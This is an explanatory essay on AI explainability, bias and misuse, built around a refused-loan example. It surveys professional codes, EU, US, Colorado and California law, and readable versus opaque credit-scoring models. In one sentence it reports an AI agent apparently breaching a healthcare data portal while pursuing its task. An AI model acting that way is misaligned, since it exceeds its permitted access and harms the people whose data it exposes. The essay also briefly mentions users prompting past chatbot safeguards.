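# Explaining AI systems, reducing their bias and preventing their misuse: what technologists are expected to do

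## What technologists are asked to do, and the argument for it

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or recommend decisions about credit, jobs, schooling, medical care and criminal justice. Professional societies, governments and human rights groups ask the people who build these systems to explain what the systems do, find and reduce bias in them, and prevent their misuse. "Technologists" here covers software engineers and data scientists, their managers, and the companies that employ them.

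A refused loan illustrates all three demands. Suppose a woman asks her bank for an £8,000 loan. The bank feeds her income, debts, postcode and repayment record into a *scoring model*, a model trained on past cases that turns facts about a person into a score used in a decision. She scores 540, and the bank lends only at 580 and above, so it turns her down. She wants to know why, and if the reason is a debt she paid off last year, she wants someone to correct it. She may also wonder whether the bank refuses women, or people from her part of town, more often than others who repay just as well. The third demand is to prevent people from misusing the model. A fraudster could send it hundreds of invented applications to learn which false answers pass, or the bank's sales staff could search the low scores for desperate people who might accept a costlier loan.

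### The basic terms

The company that built the model is its *developer*. The bank, which uses it on people, is the *deployer*. One organisation can be both.

*Transparency* means making facts about a system available, including whether the bank uses one, what it is for, what data it uses and how the developer tested it. The bank could publish all of that and the applicant would still not know why she scored 540. She would need an *explanation*, an account meant for a particular person of why a system gave a particular output or how it generally behaves. *Explainability* is the degree to which anyone can give such accounts of a system's outputs. *Interpretability* is understanding how a model works inside, whether by reading a simple model directly or by studying a complex one. An engineer often wants that understanding, but the applicant mostly wants to know what to do about her loan.

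A system is *biased* if it systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that the purpose of the decision cannot justify. A lender that rejects people who have defaulted twice is not biased against them, because the purpose of lending justifies the difference. A model that gives lower scores to women who repay as reliably as men is biased. This can happen even if nobody entered anyone's sex, because a first name or a gap in employment can reveal it.

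*Misuse* is use of a working system for harm, or for a purpose its developer has ruled out. The word "working" distinguishes misuse from a fault in the system. When the fraudster learns which answers pass, the model is working as its developer intended, and the remedy is mainly to control who can query it and how often. When the model marks the applicant down for a debt she has paid, the fault is in the model, and tighter access would not help her. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, made the same distinction in an interview with Shao (2026), *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*. He listed misuse by people, such as fraud and cyber-attacks, separately from the possibility that systems pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways. Shao's example of the latter is an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps, which reportedly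 breached a data portal linked to Australia's public healthcare system in June 2026.

Misuse and faults in the system can overlap. If a bank runs mortgage applications through a model built for car loans, against the developer's written instructions, the bank is misusing it. If the developer never wrote down what the model was for, the same bad decisions are at least partly the developer's fault. Someone who uses prompts to get past a chatbot's safeguards has both misused it and found a fault in it.

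### Why a trained model is hard to read

An ordinary program is a set of rules that one programmer writes and another can read. Training a model instead starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer runs past cases through the formula, compares each output with what happened (such as whether a borrower repaid) and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, and nobody chooses the final values. A person can still read the result if the formula is simple. For example, a credit model might start everyone at 600, subtract 40 for each missed payment and add 2 for each year in the same job. An applicant with two missed payments and ten years in her job would score 540, and she could work out that one fewer missed payment would have given her 580.

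Developers often choose more complicated formulas in the hope of better predictions. One common kind adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions. Income may appear in half of the trees, combined with a different factor each time, so that a higher income raises the score for people with few debts and barely changes it for others. No single number then measures how much income contributed. In a large neural network, which can have billions of parameters, usually no single parameter represents income or reliability. An engineer can look at every parameter and trace every calculation, and still be unable to tell the applicant, in terms she would understand, what the model relied on.

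### Who makes the demand, and in what words

The first intergovernmental standard on AI was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse it. The recommendation addresses "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy it. They should provide "plain and easy-to-understand information" on the data, factors or logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful". They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it, whether or not this is "feasible and useful", though both duties are subject to what is "appropriate to the context". AI actors should manage risks, including harmful bias, throughout a system's life. The latest revision, in May 2024,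 added safeguards against uses outside the intended purpose and against misuse, whether intentional or not.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, addresses its code of ethics to individuals. ACM (2018) asks them to take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its builders should reassess them frequently or keep the system out of use. They should design against accidental and intentional misuse, and where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system. Under the code, failing to design for inclusiveness may count as discrimination, so a developer can breach it without being prejudiced. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, called computing professionals "the first line of defense against the misuse of technology" in a letter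 introducing the code.

ACM's policy committees followed with more specific guidance. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (lead authors Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) encourages developers to document how they selected data, variables and models, to record how they looked for bias, and to let third parties test the result. It distinguishes explanations from after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the system reached its conclusion. It uses "interpretability" for the procedure an algorithm follows and "explainability" for its specific decisions, which differs a little from the usage above.

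Human rights groups base their argument on the right to equal treatment. Access Now (2018) announced the Toronto Declaration, which it drafted with Amnesty International and a committee of activists and academics. The declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, asks developers to correct for discrimination when they design a model and choose its training data. It also asks them to submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses to independent auditors and to publish the risks they find. It says companies should not deploy a system in a setting where the risk is too high or impossible to reduce.

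The demand has continued as the technology has changed. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, asked in October 2026 who is responsible when an algorithm wrongly denies someone a job. He answered in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility* that "an algorithm's complexity cannot excuse the erosion of accountability", meaning that institutions must stay answerable for what their systems do. None of these documents is a statute, though some laws separately require organisations to explain their decisions. Much of the wording is soft ("encouraged", "as appropriate"), and agreement among so many bodies is weak evidence that the tasks are feasible.

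### The argument, step by step

The codes mostly state duties and spend little time deriving them. The reasoning behind them goes roughly like this:

1. Opaque systems hide error and prejudice.
2. Developers know the most about these systems and control the most about them.
3. Explanations let other people detect faults and contest them.
4. Developers can foresee misuse.
5. Whoever is best able to prevent a harm ought to prevent it.

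So developers must explain their systems, reduce bias in them and guard against misuse.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 5, though people who make the argument often leave it unstated. The UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights does state it in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), where it says it wants responsibility to sit with those best able to prevent harm. Unlike the other four premises, which are claims of fact, premise 5 is a moral claim that no experiment will settle.

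To support premise 1, someone has to show that faults last longer in opaque systems than in readable ones, or than in the decisions of human loan officers, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. Examples of biased opaque systems are easy to find, but they don't show this. The Toronto Declaration cites a growing body of evidence that machine learning systems, which can be opaque, contribute to discrimination, but that leaves open how much of the discrimination opacity caused. Outsiders can also find some bias without looking inside a model, by comparing refusal rates and later repayments across groups. The premise looks stronger for a single wrong decision, such as the one involving the debt already paid, because group averages wouldn't reveal it.

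Opacity also has causes that better mathematics would not remove. Baeza-Yates and Matthews list five reasons for it: people do not know that someone is using their data; the algorithm is hard to interpret; transparency costs too much; it would expose trade secrets or help people game the system; or it would violate someone's privacy. Only the second is a property of the model, and the rest depend largely on what organisations choose to collect, spend and disclose, which is a reason to address the demand for transparency to companies as well as to researchers.

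Evidence for premise 2 would be a record, for real systems, of who knew what and who could have changed it. The loan developer knows the training data and the test results, but the bank knows its own applicants, set the cut-off, and sees what happens after a refusal. So the premise holds for the inside of the model and much less for its effects. A developer who never tested for bias also has no special knowledge of it, despite having the best opportunity to find it. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired ACM's US policy council, said in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* that bias can arise "even with the best of intentions", partly because complex software produces results nobody anticipated.

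Testing premise 3 requires experiments that give explanations to some people and not others, then count how many wrong decisions each group catches. Even a good result would support only half of the premise, because contesting a decision also requires someone at the bank with the power to reverse it. The explanation must also be true. Baeza-Yates and Matthews warn that an incorrect explanation can be worse than none, for instance in medicine, where one symptom may fit many illnesses.

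Premise 4 is hard to judge in hindsight, because almost any misuse looks foreseeable once it has happened. A fair test would compare the misuses developers wrote down before release with what people then did. Developers can probably predict broad categories of misuse; anyone selling a credit model, for example, can expect fraud. Particular schemes are harder to predict, and the premise gives the argument little support unless the developer can also block the misuse without shutting out too many legitimate users.

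### Whether technologists are the right people to carry the duty

Premise 2 is also the one that critics dispute. In the loan example, the bank, not the developer, set the cut-off at 580 and decided that no human would review refusals, and legislators decide whether a bank may do so. The Toronto Declaration assigns the primary duty to protect human rights to states. Baeza-Yates and Matthews want the bodies that use algorithms to answer for the resulting decisions, even when nobody can explain those decisions in detail. The objection is stronger for general-purpose systems. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that frontier AI, the most capable kind, can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task. The developer of a frontier system cannot list all its uses, let alone approve each one. Executives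 from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee in February 2026 that responsibility for harm should lie with whoever has control, whether that is the developer, the deployer or the user, according to a secondary account, Okoone's *Global coordination is essential for effective AI governance and human rights protection*.

Even if all of this is true, the developer may still have duties. The bank may be unable to retrain the model, and it cannot document training data it has never seen. The OECD text already divides responsibility by holding AI actors accountable according to their roles, the context and their ability to act. In the loan case, the developer would document the data, test for differences between groups, supply a way to explain scores and state which uses it rules out. The bank would choose the cut-off score, check refusals among its own customers, and give the applicant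 an explanation and a person to complain to. Parliament would decide which decisions require these steps and what happens to firms that skip them.

When responsibility is shared, each party can blame another. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and worse placed to spot risks. Baeza-Yates and Matthews add that nobody should use transparency to transfer responsibility. A developer would be doing this if it published sixty pages of known limitations and then blamed every failure on a bank that had not read them. Shared responsibility therefore answers the objection only where a law or contract assigns each task to a particular party.

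UK law on AI is patchy, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that the committee's 20 recommendations would require due diligence from developers as well as deployers. The government's deadline to reply has since passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Until legislators act, developers' choices stand by default, which is a practical reason to ask more of developers now. But it doesn't justify leaving the matter to them, because market forces give a company little incentive to weigh risks to other people against its own interests.

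Another objection is that the word "technologist" does not distinguish a company from its staff. An engineer who notices that the loan model scores women lower usually cannot postpone the launch, buy better data or publish the finding. Pancake's letter makes ethical conduct "the personal responsibility of every professional", which can end up placing blame on the person with the least power to act. The ACM code partly addresses this. It gives more responsibility to leaders, including anyone with influence or managerial duties, and asks everyone else for things an employee can do: report signs of risk, refuse an assignment on ethical grounds, and consider whistleblowing if leaders fail to act. Employees can lose their jobs for taking these steps. ACM can discipline a member who breaks the code, but it cannot protect a member from an employer, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade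 Committee counts protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in UK rules. It seems fairer to place the three demands on the organisation and the managers who control its budget and release dates, and to expect engineers to look for faults and report them in writing to someone who can act.

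## Finding out who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

Before anyone writes an explanation, they should work out who will read it and what that person has to decide. At least five parties could ask why the bank turned down the £8,000 loan, and they have different questions:

- The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether it is true, and what would change the answer.
- The bank employee who reviews her complaint has to decide whether to overrule the score. That takes the evidence behind the score, such as a letter confirming that she repaid the debt, and some idea of where the model tends to go wrong.
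- The bank, as deployer, wants to know whether the model suits its own customers and how to use it lawfully.
- A regulator wants to know whether the bank follows the law across thousands of refusals. That takes records, and sometimes access to confidential material.
- The developer wants to know why the model errs. If one repaid debt still counts against one applicant, a late data feed may be hurting everyone.

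No single document serves all five. The full formula helps the developer and perhaps the regulator, but most applicants couldn't use it. A two-line reason that suits the applicant won't show a regulator whether the bank refuses women more often than men.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has some unusually concrete wording on the middle three. A reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also be able to find out what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data that went in and the main factors that produced it. Developers must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and, as far as they know them, the categories of training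 data. They must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years, which gives the state's attorney general something to inspect.

The laws differ most in what they give the applicant.

### The right to an explanation in EU privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about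 the logic involved". The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its preamble, so lawyers argued for years over whether people had that right.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled that argument in favour of the right. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic. The company claimed a trade secret and went to court, which ruled against it in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but this did not let her understand how it had produced the score.

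That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already told CK enough, even though the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged that decision in court. The information she had received also showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had led the operator to treat her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what CK should receive. The expert's list was long:

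- her personal data used as factors
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company assigned her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value
- scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet that standard, but the company must still give an explanation even if the calculation is complex. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a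 *counterfactual explanation*, and for the loan applicant it might read, "With one fewer missed payment you would have scored 580, and we would have lent."

Because of the word "actually", a plausible account of how such scores usually work is not enough. If the Vienna court confirms that the operator received a worse assessment than the one CK saw, the company has to explain the difference. The expert's list was also meant to let people check what a company told them, because the Vienna judges feared that a company could otherwise send false information. A short explanation does not serve that purpose. The Court of Justice confirmed that CK can check her own data, but it did not add a right to everything she would need to test the explanation.

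Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court. That body weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. It may withhold some of the material but should not withhold all of it. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

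This protects applicants less in practice than in law. In this dispute over a phone contract, more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the Court's judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the judgment only interprets the law, and the Austrian court still has to decide the dispute. Few refused customers would persist that long. A company that wants to comply could avoid most of this trouble by preparing the short explanation before anyone complains.

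The other weak point is the word "solely". Dun & Bradstreet did not refuse the contract; the operator did. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), the Court had held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. But suppose a loan officer reads the whole file and treats the 540 as one consideration among several. Article 22 then probably does not apply, and the applicant's claim to the model's logic is much less certain, though she can still ask for her data. (The UK has its own amended version of the GDPR, and EU rulings made since 2021 do not bind its courts.)

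### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with the deployer and the affected person in separate articles. Article 13 requires the developer of a "high-risk" system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The accompanying instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, the information needed to explain its output. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants.

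Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer that made a decision about them for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of its main elements. The decision must rest on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so Article 86 could help the applicant whose loan officer read the file. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

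It is not clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Those requirements, including Article 13, are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment kept the Act's general start date of August 2026 except for provisions with their own dates, and the timeline lists no separate date for Article 86. On a literal reading, the right already exists. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed chapter. If the delay covers Article 6 too, there may not yet be any legally high-risk systems to which Article 86 could apply.

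A deployer would be rash to refuse requests based on the second reading, but it may have trouble answering them, because until December 2027 the system's developer has no duty under Article 13 to supply the necessary information. An applicant who wants an answer now should rely on the GDPR first.

### Credit refusal notices in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became a concern. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so the lender may not simply cite its internal standards or tell her that her score of 540 was too low.

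A phrase such as "number of missed payments" can be enough, since the official commentary on Regulation B does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. The applicant would learn what hurt her application, but not how much it mattered or what would have been enough for approval. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may help her more with the debt she has already repaid. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and she can get a free copy and dispute the mistake with that agency. Neither law entitles her to have a person at the bank review the refusal.

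State legislators are now building on these notices. Under Colorado's new law, a lender does not have to send a second notice if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. An ordinary federal notice probably won't, because federal law does not require lenders to describe an automated system's role. The lender can add a brief description of that role, with instructions for how applicants can use their rights under state law.

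### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but never applied it. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. Most of what remains concerns disclosure, correction and review. California's regulations on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy act, take effect on the same day as Colorado's new act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compared the two in *A view from DC*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

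California and Colorado treat human involvement differently. California's rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A bank whose loan officer reviews every file this way would therefore be exempt from California's rules but still covered by Colorado's.

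California's rules apply only to companies that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. Both states cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado also covers insurance and essential government services, but its act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules, and it exempts most health-care providers except in their role as employers.

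For a loan applicant, the biggest difference between Colorado's and California's laws is which data they cover. Colorado's act covers several data sets that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). California's privacy act does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, which includes most of what a bank learns from a loan application. So although California's rules name lending as a covered field, an applicant refused by a California bank would probably have to rely on the federal notice.

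Where California's rules do apply, people learn more in advance than they do in Colorado. When it collects their data or earlier, the business must tell them how the system works, which kinds of data affect the output, what part a human plays and how to opt out. Beforehand, Colorado requires only a prominent public notice that the deployer uses such a system, with instructions for learning more.

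Within 30 days of a refusal, Colorado's deployers must send the person, without being asked, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it, an explanation of the person's rights, and a simple way to ask for more. On request, the person can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer has passed these on. In California the person has to ask, but can then find out the system's purpose, how it processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result.

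In Colorado the applicant could have the record of the repaid debt corrected but not her score of 540, because the right to correction doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. To get a new decision she would need human review, which the deployer owes her only "to the extent commercially reasonable". California's rules on automated decisions contain no right to correction, though its general privacy law does. A Californian business must either let people opt out beforehand or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Exceptions include some tools that only assess whether a job applicant can do the work.

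Enforcement in Colorado looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 most violators whose breach can be fixed will first get 60 days to fix it. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. In the EU, CK could go to the data protection authority and to court herself.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

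The act requires Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The act itself requires a description of the system's role in a refusal, but not the reasons for the refusal. Draft rules that Weiser's office published on 11 August 2026 would require the reasons too. According to the law firm Seyfarth, a notice would have to state the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity" and describe the roles of the system and of any human reviewers. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that generic references to "internal policies" would not be enough. This is close to the federal rule for lenders.

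The August draft matters to developers mainly because a deployer that could not explain the reasons for an output would be breaking the rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that if a vendor cannot produce the main reasons for an individual output, employers in Colorado could not use its tool for employment decisions. Customers would then have to check explainability before buying.

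The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. No report of final rules had appeared by early December. Davis Polk says the act's start date depends on the rules being finished in time, but the act's section on its effective date contains no such condition.

Business groups want more time to comply and less detailed disclosures. The US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber also objects to the draft's presumption that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome was consistent with it. It says this confuses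 correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the system would trigger the presumption. It opposes naming every source of personal data, down to the particular data broker, and giving people their final scores, which it fears would help outsiders reverse-engineer the models. Banking and technology groups also complained of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

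The complaint about time seems fair, since companies may see the final text only weeks or days before it binds them. The complaint about the presumption is weaker, because a deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and it is the deployer who has that evidence. Without the presumption, the applicant or the attorney general would have to prove what a loan officer was thinking.

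Consumer groups think the draft asks too little. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the rules a positive step but pointed to provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

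The act itself gives them grounds for worry. A deployer can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the consumer that it is withholding something. At least at first, the deployer decides whether the secret is genuine, whereas an EU company has to show the material to a court or regulator. A developer can also withhold information from the deployer if it says that it is doing so, and the deployer owes the consumer only the details about the system and its data that it received. A bank with many refusals and few staff can argue that reviewing them is not "commercially reasonable". Consumers cannot sue under the act, even if the attorney general's office is too busy to take up their complaints. Better rules could narrow some of these gaps, for instance by defining when review is commercially reasonable, but only the legislature can let consumers sue.

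Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. xAI argued, among other things, that the provisions on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views, according to the National Law Review. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement at both sides' request. The pause covers alleged violations up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order gave xAI 28 days after new rules or a replacement law to request the injunction or amend its complaint, according to HR Dive (2026).

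It is unclear how far that pause reaches. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and treated the suspension as covering the new act. But the order predates the new act, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the state as promising not to enforce the law against xAI. The Chamber's request for a grace period also suggests that its members do not feel protected. The new act dropped the duty of care to prevent discrimination, so xAI may have to change its case to a challenge to compulsory disclosure. A company with customers in Colorado should probably prepare for 1 January.

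### What a refused applicant could obtain

In the table's hypothetical case, the applicant asked a bank in each place for the same loan, and each bank refused her because of her score.

| Regime | Does it apply to her? | What she could learn | Correcting the repaid debt | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, if the decision was solely automated or drew strongly on another company's score | On request, which of her data the bank used and how; possibly what would have changed the result | Yes | Yes, if the bank relied on a contract or her consent |
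| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Since August 2026 on a literal reading; perhaps not until December 2027 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not under this article | Not under this article |
| US: federal credit laws | Yes | The specific principal reasons; the name of the credit agency, if the bank used a report | Yes, by disputing the credit report | No |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, subject to the lawsuit | Within 30 days, the system's role; on request, the types and sources of data; the principal reasons, if the final rules keep that duty | Yes, but not the score itself | Where "commercially reasonable" |
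| California: automated decision rules | From 1 January 2027, but probably not for a bank loan | Where the rules apply, on request: the system's purpose, how it used her data, its output and how the business used it | Only under the general privacy law | Where the rules apply, an opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions |

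## Explaining one decision of a scoring model

Early on, the developer of a scoring model chooses between a *readable model*, which is simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation, and an opaque one. With a readable model, the calculation is the explanation. An opaque model needs a second method to produce an *after-the-fact explanation* ("post-hoc" in the research literature), which may lack *faithfulness*, meaning it may not match what actually produced the output.

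Both approaches are common in credit scoring. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports that readable scorecards are still the default in regulated consumer lending. Researchers increasingly combine large sets of decision trees with an explanation method, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

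### How to read a readable model

The simplest kind is a points table. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that estimates whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Its five lines all concern age and prior arrests. Two or more prior arrests add a point, and so does being 18 to 24 at release, while being 40 or older subtracts one. The total converts to a risk:

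| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, which means a risk of 26.9%. Either of them could check the facts, see that age accounts for the whole difference, and notice that the table leaves out whether they have a job. An algorithm chose the points by balancing prediction errors against a penalty for each extra line in the table.

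A lender's scorecard works in much the same way. The developer sorts each input into bands and gives each band a value equal to the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the share of good payers who fall in the band divided by the share of defaulters who do. If 5% of good payers and 20% of defaulters had missed two payments, that band is worth ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39. A logistic regression then weights the values for an applicant's bands, adds them up and converts the total into a probability.

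An *additive model* is more flexible, because it learns a separate curve for each input:

$$\text{total} = b + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{missed payments}) + f_3(\text{years in job}) + \dots$$

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading example, stores each curve as a lookup table and can add tables for selected pairs of inputs. Suppose the loan applicant's score starts at *b* = 0.8, her income contributes −0.4, her two missed payments −1.1 and her ten years in the job +0.3. The total is −0.4, which converts to a 40% chance of repaying, since 1/(1 + e^0.4) is about 0.40. The bank can send her those numbers, which are a faithful explanation because the model adds them to calculate her score.

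An EBM can be easy to read for a single decision even if nobody will ever check the whole model, because explaining one applicant's score takes only one cell from each table. The full model can be large. In Krishnamoorthy's (2026) tests on 24 real datasets, reported in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, the average EBM had 2,278 table cells, more than the 1,674 end points in the trees of one of the opaque models it was compared with.

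### The case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her reasons is that an after-the-fact explanation cannot match the opaque model everywhere. If it did, a bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot know which group she is in.

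An explanation can correctly predict a model's output and still misdescribe how the model calculated it. In the American data Rudin works with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule based on race could often predict the output of a model that never receives race as an input. A defendant told that such a model rated him dangerous because he was black would be misinformed about how it worked.

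Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission at once in a points table.

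More controversially, Rudin calls it a myth that a model must trade accuracy for readability, particularly when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. A three-rule model based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. A readable additive model from a project Rudin had worked on won a prize anyway, and she reports that opaque models performed no better on FICO's data.

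Rudin argues that a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but one may not exist for a given bank's data. She also concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that a company selling individual scores may lose its business if customers can see the formula.

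### Whether readability costs accuracy

Most comparisons use a measure called AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

EBMs are almost as accurate as boosted trees, the opaque models that many lenders would otherwise use. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9080 for the EBM, compared with 0.9079 for XGBoost and 0.9094 for LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a heart-disease screening study, reports an AUC of 0.8430 for both the EBM and XGBoost. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, more compact readable models scored about 0.01 lower but had around 135 parts to inspect instead of thousands.

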